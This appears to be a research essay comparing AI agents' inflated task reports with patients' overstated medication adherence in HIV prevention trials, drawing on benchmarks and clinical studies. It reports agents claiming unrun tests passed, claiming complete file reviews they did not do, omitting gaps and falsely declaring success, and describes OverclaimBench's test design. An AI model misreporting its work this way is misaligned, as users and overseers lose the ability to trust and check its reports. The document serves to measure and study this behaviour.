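# Measuring the gap between what AI agents say they did and what they did: lessons from medication adherence research

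## What is compared: a report and an independent record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and it usually ends with a message describing what it did. Studies from 2025 and 2026 checked such messages against logs of the agents' actions and found that many claim more than the agent did. Medicine has faced a similar problem for longer, because patients take most of their tablets at home and doctors find out whether they took them mainly by asking. For more than forty years, researchers have compared patients' answers with evidence that does not depend on the patient's word, such as the pills left in the bottle or the drug level in the blood. They found that this evidence has faults too, and much of what they learned concerns those faults.

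One case comes from VOICE, a trial of tablets and a vaginal gel for preventing HIV among 5,029 women in Uganda, Zimbabwe and South Africa. *How Presentation of Drug Detection Results Changed Reports of Product Adherence* (Musara, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) quotes a Zimbabwean woman from the tablet group who told an interviewer after the trial, "I didn't skip taking my tablets." The laboratory had detected no tenofovir, the drug in her tablets, in any of the blood samples it tested from her quarterly visits. After the researchers showed her this result, she said in a group discussion that she had taken the tablets "here and there", because talk in the waiting room had made her afraid of falling ill.

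The other case is a coding session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers had handed work to an agent. One agent's closing message included the sentence "All tests pass." Tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as intended, and a tool called a test runner executes them. The agent never started a test runner. The relevant stretch of the log holds twelve actions, all of them either file reads or text searches through the test files.

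### The terms on each side

A tool call is a structured request from the model, for instance to open a file or run a command. The software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, executes the request and returns the result. The transcript is the stored sequence of messages, calls and results, and the agent's report is the message it addresses to the user at the end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The end state, which is separate from the transcript and the report, is the condition of that database once the agent has finished.

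Adherence is the extent to which a patient takes a medicine as agreed with whoever prescribed it. Lam and Fresco (2015), in *Medication Adherence Measures*, take this definition from the World Health Organization and divide the behaviour into starting the medicine, keeping to the regimen and stopping. It is a matter of degree: someone who misses every third tablet and someone who gives up two thirds of the way through a course have swallowed the same number. Clinical researchers mostly rely on four kinds of record:

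- An electronic cap stores the date and time of each opening of the pill bottle.
- A pill count subtracts the tablets a patient brings back from the tablets the pharmacy handed out.
- Refill data show when the patient collected each new supply.
- An assay measures the drug or its breakdown products in blood, urine or another sample.

Only the assay shows that the drug entered the body. The other three methods record what happened to a container or at a pharmacy counter, so researchers have to assume that the patient swallowed the dose. Lam and Fresco conclude that no available method is a gold standard.

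### Report, record and behaviour

The report is the observed party's account of its behaviour, and the record is evidence of that behaviour that does not depend on the account. The behaviour may be a patient swallowing or not swallowing tablets over months, or an agent running commands for an hour. Neither the report nor the record captures all of it.

A record may capture only part of the behaviour, as the Zimbabwean woman's case shows. Tenofovir has a half-life in plasma of about nine hours (Agot, Taylor and colleagues, 2014, *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*), so blood samples taken three months apart show a good deal about the days before each visit and almost nothing about the weeks between. A run of samples without the drug could come from a woman who took no tablets or from one who took them occasionally. The blood results contradict her first account and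 are consistent with her second, but the second is still a report that the samples can't confirm.

An agent's log is closer to the behaviour than a bottle cap's record of openings, since for many purposes the tool call is the action. The scaffold, not the agent, writes the log as the calls happen. There are still gaps between the log and the behaviour. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and counted a file as "touched" if at least one line found only in that file had entered the model's context, the text available to it while it works. An agent can therefore touch a file and leave nearly all of it unread, and a log of tool calls cannot show whether the model used the lines it did receive.

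Smyth and colleagues chose this lenient rule deliberately. The VOICE researchers' rule in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) was similarly lenient. The trial asked for daily use, but the rule classed a woman as non-adherent only if her drug level was low enough to indicate no use in the past week. Such rules make a false accusation of misreporting less likely, but they also miss smaller exaggerations, so their counts are likely to be too low.

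### Actions, outcomes and things not done

"I ran the tests" asserts an action and "All tests pass" asserts an outcome, so they need different evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract and classify individual claims from thousands of agent reports. Of these claims, 62.7% asserted an action, 32.0% asserted an outcome, and 5.3% asserted that the agent had not done something.

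A claim about an action needs a matching entry in the log. If the agent says it pushed its changes to a shared repository, the log should contain a push command. A claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a record of the end state, or at least of an action that checked it. For a claim like "I did not modify the config", the absence of a matching entry is evidence only to the extent that the log is complete. If the agent started a script that changed files on its own, the config may have changed without any tool call naming it.

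Patients make the same kinds of statements. A bottle cap that records openings provides evidence about "I took last night's tablet", and a blood-pressure reading provides evidence about "my blood pressure is under control". "I didn't skip" is a claim about something not done, and it covers every day of the trial, so a single blood sample can't confirm it, though one missed day is enough to refute it.

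The distinction also determines how strong a verdict the record can support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's human coder marked "All tests pass" as unsupported rather than false, because the tests might well have passed if anyone had run them. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaim" only for a report that asserts an action or degree of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Their definition requires no judgement about intent, and it applies whether or not the task succeeded. For example, an agent has overclaimed if it opens a tenth of the files and says it read them all, even if it happens to find the only defect. False success is a different fault, a claim of completion that the end state contradicts. An agent can describe every command accurately and still report false success if it wrongly concludes that the service now works.

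### The two-by-two table

Once researchers have chosen one claim and one record to compare, they can sort every case into four cells. The numbers below are invented and could describe 200 patients asked whether they took their tablets last week, or 200 agent runs in which the user asked the agent to run the tests.

| | Record shows it was done | Record shows it was not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
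| **Report says done** | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| **Report says not done** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of those who did the thing who reported doing it, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of those who did not do it who reported not doing it, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Positive predictive value is the share of "done" reports that match the record, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Agot and colleagues used this last measure in another HIV-prevention trial, FEM-PrEP, where it was the percentage of visits at which drug levels supported the adherence a woman had reported.

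Someone who has only the report needs the positive predictive value, which depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose people report with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table, but only 40 of the 200 did the thing. Then 36 of those 40 say "done", and so do 96 of the other 160. Of these 132 reports, 36, or 27%, match the record, even though people are no less honest than before. A positive predictive value measured in a group that mostly does what it should will therefore overstate how far reports can be trusted in a group that mostly does not.

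The gap between two averages can also understate how many individual reports are wrong. In the table, 75% report having done the thing and the record shows that 50% did, a gap of 25 percentage points. Yet 70 of the 200 reports (35%) are wrong, because 60 people said they had done it when they hadn't and 10 said they hadn't when they had. In the averages, those 10 errors cancel out 10 of the 60. If a study publishes only the two averages, readers can't tell how many reports were wrong.

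Studies differ in what they count as the positive finding. Adherence researchers often want to detect patients who are *not* taking their medicine, and if non-adherence is the positive finding, sensitivity and specificity swap. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) gives a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 78% for one common questionnaire, and 77% and 64% for another. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows whether the study counted adherence or non-adherence as positive.

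The report and the record must also refer to the same thing over the same period. In VOICE, the blood test could show only whether a woman had used the drug at all in the past week, so van der Straten and colleagues reduced the women's answers to the same two options. Even with so simple a question, two thirds of the women in the tablet group who reported at least one dose had blood results indicating none.

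Agents' reports are harder to classify in the table than trial participants' answers, a problem clinical researchers seldom face. A participant answers a set question, so her answer falls into one row or the other, but an agent writes free text and may not mention the matter at all. Smyth and colleagues therefore divide the runs in which an agent missed some files into admissions, explicit overclaims (52.8% of such runs across twelve models) and omissions, where the report doesn't mention the missed files. Omissions fit no cell in the table, and agents look worse if omissions are counted as "says done" than if they are dropped. Sensitivity is also much less useful for agents, though specificity and positive predictive value keep their meaning. The typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained 59 actions and its report four claims, so most of what an agent does goes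 unmentioned simply because the report is short.

### Why medicine is a useful precedent

In both fields, the one being observed writes the report and has something to gain from a favourable one. In FEM-PrEP, the women who admitted that they had not always reported missed pills said they had feared being scolded or removed from the study. An agent's training can create a similar incentive. Smyth and colleagues point to work suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores shape the model, can push models towards whatever graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

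Usually no one watches the trial participant or the agent. A Ugandan participant told Musara and colleagues' interviewers that staff cannot accuse a woman of not using the product "when the wall is your only witness". Developers could in principle check everything an agent does, since the scaffold keeps a log, but the interview research that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite found that they mostly make spot checks. Clinical researchers had to invent devices to get any record of what happened at home, whereas an agent's session generally leaves one.

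Patients and AI agents pose a similar measurement problem, but the similarity does not extend to their minds. Patients forget, feel embarrassed and want to please a nurse, and researchers know this partly because patients have told them. An agent's explanation of its own report, however, would be one more generated text that needs checking. The table requires only a statement, a record and a rule for matching them, and it does not show why the statement and the record disagree.

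### Two histories of unequal length

Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao trace the continuing debate over conflicting adherence measures to the epidemiologist Leon Gordis. According to Lam and Fresco, pill counts were the usual standard for judging other measures until electronic caps replaced them in the 1990s. HIV-prevention trials then used laboratory tests on a larger scale, and Agot and colleagues list several trials in which self-reports or pill counts showed much higher adherence than the tests did. Cheaper measures are still widely used despite the better instruments. Of the 314 studies from 2019 to 2024 that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao reviewed, 225 used questionnaires, 69 used pharmacy data, 19 used electronic monitoring and four used biological tests.

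Comparisons of this kind for AI agents go back less than two years. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had repeatedly described running code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. These claims were simple to check because any claim to have run code had to be wrong. Later studies took on harder cases. The 2026 work that Smyth and colleagues survey includes tests with deliberately broken tools, comparisons of agents' claims to have completed a task with the end state, and an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions. AI companies have begun to look for the behaviour too. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

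## How far patients' reports exceed the record

### The ordinary gap

In most studies, patients report taking somewhat more of their medicine than the record shows. For *Correlation between adherence rates measured by MEMS and self-reported questionnaires* (2010), Shi, Liu and colleagues searched three decades of literature for studies that used both an electronic cap and a questionnaire. They found 138, but could calculate the correlation between the two measures for only 11. Across these 11 studies, with 1,684 patients, mean adherence was 74.9% by cap and 84.0% by questionnaire, a gap of about nine percentage points. These means give a study of 26 patients the same weight as one of 568. Weighting by size widens the gap to about 11 points.

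The gap was larger where patients took less of their medicine. In the six studies where the cap recorded less than 70% adherence, patients overstated it by 14 points on average. In the other five, the average overstatement was three points, and in the smallest of them, an HIV study, patients reported less adherence (86%) than the cap recorded (91%). This difference arises partly because a group that takes 93% of its doses can overstate by at most seven points. The difference also makes good and poor adherence look more alike in questionnaires than they are.

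Shi and colleagues put the pooled correlation between the measures at 0.45, which means that differences in one account for about a fifth of the differences in the other. They concluded that questionnaires provide "a good estimate" of adherence, but a correlation can't show that. If every patient overstated adherence by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer was wrong. In one of the 11 studies, the correlation was 0.46, yet patients reported 78% adherence and the caps recorded 53%. Shi and colleagues, whose work the drug company Eli Lilly funded, acknowledge that future studies should also measure agreement.

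A gap appears even when people write down each dose as they give it instead of relying on memory. For *Adherence to home fortification with micronutrient powders in Kenyan pre-school children* (2018), Teshome, Oriaro and colleagues gave the parents of 338 children a bottle of 30 sachets and asked them to mix one into the child's food every day. Parents ticked a form after each meal and kept the empty sachets. The bottle's cap recorded openings without the parents' knowledge. The research assistants, most of whom did not know either, told them it kept the powder dry and clean. The share of children who received at least 24 of the 30 sachets was 83.9% by the forms, 86.3% by the count of empty sachets, and 60.6% by the cap.

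The cap may have missed some doses here, since a parent who took out three sachets at once would have opened it only once. In about a fifth of households, an older sibling or another relative gave the powder, so some parents may have reported in good faith on doses they did not see. Counting the empty sachets could not confirm that children took the doses, because anyone can empty a sachet without feeding the powder to a child.

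A small Dutch study shows how the choice of cut-off affects the result. In *Self-reported versus 'true' adherence in heart failure patients* (2012), Nieuwenhuis, Jaarsma and colleagues asked 37 patients how often they took their tablets as prescribed, and all answered "always". Electronic caps showed that 28 (76%) reached the study's threshold of 88%. The group took 94% of its doses, so for most patients "always" was at worst a small exaggeration. One man exaggerated more, as the cap recorded 198 of his 268 tablets over 134 days.

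### The VOICE interviews

The gap was much larger in the HIV-prevention trial VOICE. The trial's main report, *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015), gives a mean adherence of 90% based on the women's interviews. After the trial, laboratories tested stored blood from a random sample of the women who had received active drug. Van der Straten and colleagues then picked one quarterly visit at random for each of 314 women in the tablet group and compared her blood result with her answers. By the blood tests, 69% had not used the drug in the past week, but only 4% said so in face-to-face interviews.

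Interview answers were available for 306 of the women:

| | Blood indicates no use in past week | Blood indicates some use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported no dose** | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| **Reported at least one dose** | 197 | 98 | 295 |
| **Total** | 208 | 98 | 306 |

The interviews identified 11 of the 208 women who were not taking the tablets (a sensitivity for non-use of about 5%) and misclassified none of the 98 who were (a specificity of 100%). Taking the answers at face value would have classified 36% of the women correctly, compared with about 68% if one had assumed that no one was taking the tablets.

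In the table, the chance that a woman had taken a tablet that week was 98 in 306, or 32%. Among women who said they had taken at least one, it was 98 in 295, or 33%. This claim carried almost no information, because nearly every woman made it, whether or not she had taken anything. Among women who said they had taken none, the chance was zero in this sample.

An admission of taking no dose was therefore strong evidence, but a claim to have taken one was weak evidence. Only 11 women made that admission in interviews, and two thirds of the whole group were non-users, so some agreement with the blood results would be expected by chance. Even so, 11 women picked at random would all have been non-users only about once in 75 tries. When the women answered the same question on a computer, 19 reported no dose, and the blood results agreed with all 19. In the vaginal gel group, swabs agreed with all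 four admissions made in interviews and with eight of the nine made on the computer.

Van der Straten and colleagues found few characteristics that identified the women who overreported. In the tablet group, unmarried women and those very worried about catching HIV overreported somewhat more often. Adding the computer answers and the count of returned tablets to the interviews did not help much either. Together, the three measures scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

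### Admissions and claims in other studies

Adherence researchers often treat it as a general rule that patients who admit missing doses did miss them. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite earlier work in heart failure for this rule, but could not test it because none of their patients admitted missing doses. A pilot study of counselling for women taking hormone-blocking drugs after breast cancer fits the rule. In *Motivational Interviewing Counseling to Increase Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Diverse Patients*, Wheeler, Spencer and colleagues (2023) report that when women said they were missing doses, the cap records generally agreed. Of the women who said they were taking at least 80% of their doses, 31% took fewer than that according to the cap. However, the question covered the past two weeks and the cap about a year, so some of those women may have reported the two weeks accurately.

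A much larger study, *Using Tenofovir Diphosphate Levels to Evaluate Factors Associated With PrEP Non-Adherence* (Torres, Silva and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,096 young gay and bisexual men and transgender women in Brazil, Mexico and Peru who were taking pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), HIV drugs taken to prevent infection. Participants estimated how many pills they had missed in the past 30 days, and a laboratory measured whether dried blood spots held enough drug for protection, roughly the level from four pills a week. Overall, 62% of samples had a protective level. The level was protective in 77% of cases where participants reported missing no more than about two pills, and too low in 70% of cases where they reported missing more.

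Admissions were again stronger evidence than claims, though by a much smaller margin than in VOICE. An admission raised the chance of a low level by 32 points, from 38% to 70%. Claims were correct more often, but protective levels were common to begin with, so a claim raised the chance of one by only 15 points, from 62% to 77%. Both results are probably slightly too high, because Torres and colleagues chose the cutoff between a claim and an admission to fit the same data.

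In one American trial, participants appear to have taken their pills more often than they reported, contrary to the usual pattern. Cooper, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacologic Drug Detection and Self-Reported Adherence*, compared computer questionnaires with blood levels at 718 visits by 370 participants. Participants reported taking their pills daily at 43% of visits, but their blood levels were consistent with daily use at 65%. Blood levels were consistent with daily use at 225 of the 306 visits (74%) where participants reported it, and at 242 of the 412 visits (59%) where they reported taking fewer pills.

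This apparent underreporting may partly reflect the two measures' different thresholds for daily use. To count as reporting daily use, a participant had to score at least 96 out of 100 on questions about the whole past month. Someone who missed two pills out of 30 would score about 93 on the question that asked for a percentage. The blood test was less strict, because someone who misses an occasional pill can still reach the level that most daily users reach. Many of the 242 reports of less-than-daily use that the blood test contradicted may therefore have been accurate, with too few missed pills for the test to detect. Although the averages suggest underreporting, the blood test did not support 81 claims of daily use.

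The VOICE women's admissions differed because they said they had taken nothing for a week, and the blood test could check this because it could detect a single dose. The rule that admissions are reliable holds when the record is detailed enough to show the admitted lapse.

The proportion of non-users who admit it also varies far more than VOICE alone would suggest. *A cross-sectional study evaluating the frequency of HIV drug resistance mutations* (2025) covers people who caught HIV while enrolled in PrEP programmes. Of the 106 whose blood held little or no drug, 65 (61%) described their adherence as poor or fair, while in VOICE 5% of non-users admitted taking nothing. The people in the 2025 study had just tested positive for HIV, which may have made it harder to claim perfect adherence, and they no longer had a trial place to lose.

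### Similar reports, different behaviour

FEM-PrEP, which tested a daily pill combining tenofovir with a second drug in African women, ended with a gap much like the one in VOICE. Agot and colleagues checked four measures against drug levels in 150 of its participants over 1,172 visits:

| What the woman reported, or the pill count implied | Visits where drug levels supported it |
|---|---|
| At least one pill in the past 7 days | 42.2% (490 of 1,162) |
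| Pills on at least 6 of the past 7 days | 38.0% (420 of 1,105) |
| "Usually" or "always" took pills in the past 4 weeks | 28.7% (329 of 1,146) |
| Pill count: no more than 1 day missed since last visit | 26.2% (249 of 952) |

These are positive predictive values, and they fell during the trial, from 27–56% across the four measures at week 4 to 23–30% at week 52. Such values can fall because people report less honestly or because the behaviour becomes rarer. The women reported taking at least one pill in the past week at 99.6% of visits, and Agot and colleagues suggest that pill use may have fallen without any change in how the women reported it.

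*Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports that drug levels rose and fell over the year for 60% of the same 150 women, and indicated that 23% rarely or never took the pill. A woman whose pill-taking varied could therefore give the same answer every month and be right in some months but not others.

The pattern is clearer when FEM-PrEP and VOICE are compared with trials in which participants did take their pills. Van der Straten and colleagues note that self-report overestimated adherence by only 14 to 16% in Partners PrEP and TDF2. The reported figures below come from *A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* and, for VOICE, from Marrazzo and colleagues. The detection figures come from *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women*, except the iPrEx figure, which covers uninfected participants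 and comes from the systematic review. The reductions in infection for the three successful trials come from *Pharmacogenomics of drug transporters for antiretroviral long-acting pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV*.

| Trial of the combined daily pill | Participants | Reported adherence | Samples with drug | Reduction in HIV infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners PrEP | Couples in which one partner had HIV, Kenya and Uganda | 92% (pill count) | 81% | 75% |
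| TDF2 | Heterosexual adults, Botswana | 94% | 81% | 62% |
| iPrEx | Men who have sex with men and transgender women, several continents | 95% | 51% | 44% |
| FEM-PrEP | Women, Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania | 95% | 36% | None shown |
| VOICE | Women, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 90% | 29% | None shown |

Across the trials, reported adherence ranges from 90% to 95%, and drug detection from 29% to 81%. No one could have used the reports to tell which trials were going well. Almost all the variation in the gap comes from how many people took the drug.

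A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a trial's participants were unusually honest. In TDF2, reported adherence was 94%, and 81% of samples contained the drug. If these were shares of people, and every user reported truthfully, then 13 of every 19 non-users, about two thirds, also claimed to be taking the pills. This calculation is rough because the 94% measures adherence, not the number of people taking the pills. But it suggests that non-users in TDF2 may have answered much as those in VOICE did, and that there were fewer of them.

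It is harder to establish why so many more people took the pills in some trials than in others. Each uninfected participant in Partners PrEP had a partner with HIV, which meant a known risk and someone at home with a stake in the outcome. The women in VOICE had a mean age of 25, and four in five were unmarried. *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback* lists reasons that women in VOICE and FEM-PrEP gave for not using the products, including the chance of receiving a placebo and uncertainty over whether the drug worked. But the two trials with small gaps also had placebo groups and tested a drug that was unproven for their participants, so these reasons can't fully explain the difference.

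A study in Benin removed both uncertainties, because every participant knew she was receiving an approved drug. Mboup, Béhanzin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of adherence measurement tools used in a pre-exposure prophylaxis demonstration study*, followed 255 female sex workers who did not know that some of their blood samples would be tested for the drug. Over the whole study, 73.1% reported taking at least one pill in the past week, but only 40.9% had the drug in their blood. Perfect adherence was 56.0% by self-report and 26.8% by blood test. The women were more candid than those in VOICE, since about 27% reported taking no pills. But 59% had no detectable drug, so even if all of those reports were true, fewer than half of the non-users said they had taken none.

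Reported adherence can also fall when actual adherence falls outside placebo-controlled trials. In *A pilot program of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis in Thai youth* (2024), the share of young men who reported taking at least four pills a week fell from 95% at week 12 to 79% at week 24. The share with drug levels consistent with that dose fell from 56% to 42%. The gap stayed just under 40 points, but someone who saw only the reports would still have noticed the decline.

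The smallest recent gap appears in *Improving Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Adherence in People at Risk for HIV* (2026), an analysis of a digital programme to support PrEP users. Among 97 people with both measures, the share who were adherent by self-report did not differ significantly from the share who were adherent by drug level. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this test, as they do in a comparison of averages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.405. The researchers nevertheless used self-reports in place of missing blood results, which is safer for estimating a group average than for deciding who is protected.

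### What the false reports cost

VOICE followed its participants for 5,509 person-years, and 312 became infected with HIV. There were 61 infections in the group assigned to the combined pill and 60 in the group assigned to placebo tablets. Marrazzo and colleagues found no significant protection from any of the three products. The trial's monitoring board had already recommended stopping tenofovir tablets in September 2011 and the gel in November, because neither had a realistic prospect of showing a benefit. FEM-PrEP had closed in April 2011 for lack of efficacy, according to FHI 360 (2012), which ran the trial.

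A trial of this kind compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whether or not they take it, because this keeps the two groups comparable. The measured effect therefore shrinks when people don't take the drug. Suppose the combined pill cuts the risk of infection by 75% in women who take it, as it did across the whole drug group in Partners PrEP, and does nothing for women who don't. If 29% of women take it, and users and non-users would face the same risk without it, infections in the whole group fall by 0.29 × 75%, or about 22%.

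VOICE could not have detected the 22% reduction in infections that a highly effective but mostly unused drug would produce. It was designed to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 55% or more. Its result for the combined pill was compatible with anything from a 27% reduction to a 49% increase, a range that includes both a 22% reduction and no effect. Detection was probably even harder than this calculation implies, because the women with drug in their blood tended to be those already at lower risk of HIV.

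The false reports hid the low use while the trial was running, though they did not cause it. Interviews indicated 90% adherence and returned tablets and applicators indicated 86%, so the natural conclusion from equal infection rates was that the drug did not work in these women. The blood results that pointed to low use came after the trial.

The ambiguity lasted for years. *The effectiveness of tenofovir-based pre-exposure prophylaxis for prevention of HIV acquisition*, a 2021 review of trials in sub-Saharan African women, concluded that the evidence did not support the drug's effectiveness in this group, but named adherence as the missing factor. *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback* cites a meta-analysis that took blood levels of the drug into account and estimated 61% protection among women with more than 75% adherence. That estimate is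 more encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because women who take their pills may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their risk.

A more recent trial, PURPOSE 1, depended less on daily pill-taking. It assigned 5,338 young women and adolescent girls in South Africa and Uganda to one of two daily pills or to lenacapavir, a drug injected every 26 weeks. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* reports no infections among 2,134 participants assigned to the injection, 39 among 2,136 assigned to the newer pill and 16 among 1,068 assigned to the same combined pill that VOICE and FEM-PrEP tested. *Persistence in use of twice-yearly lenacapavir versus daily oral PrEP* (Bekker, Kiwanuka and colleagues, 2024) describes the infection rates in both pill groups as similar to the background rate, the rate expected without any preventive drug.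 Low use would explain that result, though infection rates alone cannot show how many participants took their pills. The injection largely avoided this uncertainty because participants had no daily doses to remember or report.

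## How far agents' reports exceed the record

In the HIV trials, reports exceeded the record by the widest margin where the fewest participants took their pills, since only people who miss doses can overstate how many they took. Similarly, an agent can falsely claim to have completed a task only if it has left something undone or got something wrong. Studies of agents differ mainly in how they find such cases. Some researchers set long tasks and watch for shortcuts, some collect failed runs from existing tests or make the task impossible, and others search the logs of real users. The published rates of false claims run from about 2% to about 80%.

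### Reviews that stop short

OverclaimBench, the test suite that Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, gives agents long but feasible tasks. In each of its five scenarios, the agent receives a folder of files to review. Two scenarios involve documents: the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, or vets a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off. The other three involve code: the agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews the files that configure cloud infrastructure, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. Every folder fits within the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts include a request to describe the scope of the review, and nothing in them encourages a shortcut.

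The researchers ran eight commercial models in their developers' own command-line programs and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios. This left 1,140 runs.

To score a run, a program goes through the log and lists the files the agent touched. A file counts as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands part of the work. A model judge then compares this list with the agent's closing message and any report it saved. The judge records an overclaim only if the agent says it read files in full and at least one of those files is missing from the list. An agent that searches for keywords instead of reading everything does not overclaim if it says so.

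| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was what Smyth and colleagues call misleading, meaning that it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The lenient rule also makes the complete runs look better than they were, since in 17.8% of them the agent read fewer than half of the lines. False claims of completeness were about as common when the agent had seen under 10% of the lines as when it had seen almost all of them, so oversights of a last file or two don't explain the overclaims.

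Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Some of these reports made false claims about coverage, and others didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 mentioned its coverage in every incomplete run, falsely in 36 and truthfully in 25. Grok-4.6 made only eight explicit false claims, the fewest of any model, but didn't mention the gap in 54 runs. It ranks best of the twelve models if only explicit false claims are counted, and fifth if omissions are counted too.

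To test whether the skipped files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario and listed beforehand the lines an agent would need to read to find each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all of those lines and 1.8% when they had not. They missed 32.4% of the defects (342 of 1,055) in runs where they touched every file, 42.0% in runs where they left a gap unmentioned, and 58.2% (720 of 1,237) in runs where they overclaimed.

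Agents missed the highest share of defects, 76.8%, in the runs where they admitted a gap. Missing a defect therefore depends on how much the agent read and is weak evidence about its honesty. A false claim also leaves the user with no reason to look again. Overclaims and omissions together account for 993 of the 1,702 missed defects. The comparison between 58.2% and 32.4% is rough because it pools scenarios whose defects were not equally easy to spot. If agents overclaimed more often in the harder scenarios, part of the difference comes from the scenarios.

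Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the reading among several agents would help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. In both model families, requiring subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file, though not clearly for GPT-5.6-terra. But of the reviews that still fell short, 50.3% explicitly claimed to be complete, and 83% to 100%, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. In the Claude models, incomplete reviews were more often misleading with subagents than without.

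That increase doesn't prove that delegation made the Claude models' reports less honest. Delegation turned some incomplete runs into complete ones, and the gaps in the remaining incomplete runs may have been the hardest to notice. An agent that delegates also has to rely on its helpers' reports. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

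OverclaimBench can't show how often agents overclaim in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the folders large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. Twenty repetitions per model give a good estimate for each scenario, but there are only five scenarios, and the results varied strongly between them. The models also keep changing, and Anthropic has since released a successor to Claude Fable 5, which the suite tested (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

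### Failed and impossible tasks

OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with its actions, whereas measuring false success means comparing the report with the end state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used public results from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks whether the final state is correct. Of 9,876 runs by models from eight families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by phrases in the agent's closing message. Phrases like "Your refund has been processed" counted as false success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase or neither counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 failures, human readers agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time.

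False success made up between 45% and 48% of the failures in the airline and retail domains, but 3% (15 of 442) in telecom. The domains' design may explain the difference, since only the agent can change the records in airline and retail, whereas in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can check the result independently.

Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but only the telecom domain allows this checking, and its tasks also differ from those in the other two. Telecom agents mostly troubleshoot devices, while airline and retail agents change bookings and issue refunds. The phrases Advani searched for include refunds and completed transactions, so they may catch fewer false claims about a phone that still doesn't work. Advani therefore presents the link as a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same tasks with and without a customer who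 can check.

Even if the customer's checks did cause the drop, they may not have changed what agents tend to claim. A customer who is told that the phone is fixed and finds that it isn't can say so, and the conversation continues. The false claim is then no longer in the closing message, which is the only message Advani classified.

Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so no one has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, the agent wrote "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much less capable than those in the tau2-bench collection, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also excludes two agent designs that wrote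 "success" whenever they finished, and 3,120 runs that ended with no entry.

In AppWorld, the share of failures that agents marked "success" was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made fewer calls before stopping than agents that admitted failure (23 on average, against 37). These figures don't suggest that harder tasks make agents more likely to misreport a failure, though they may give agents more occasions to fail.

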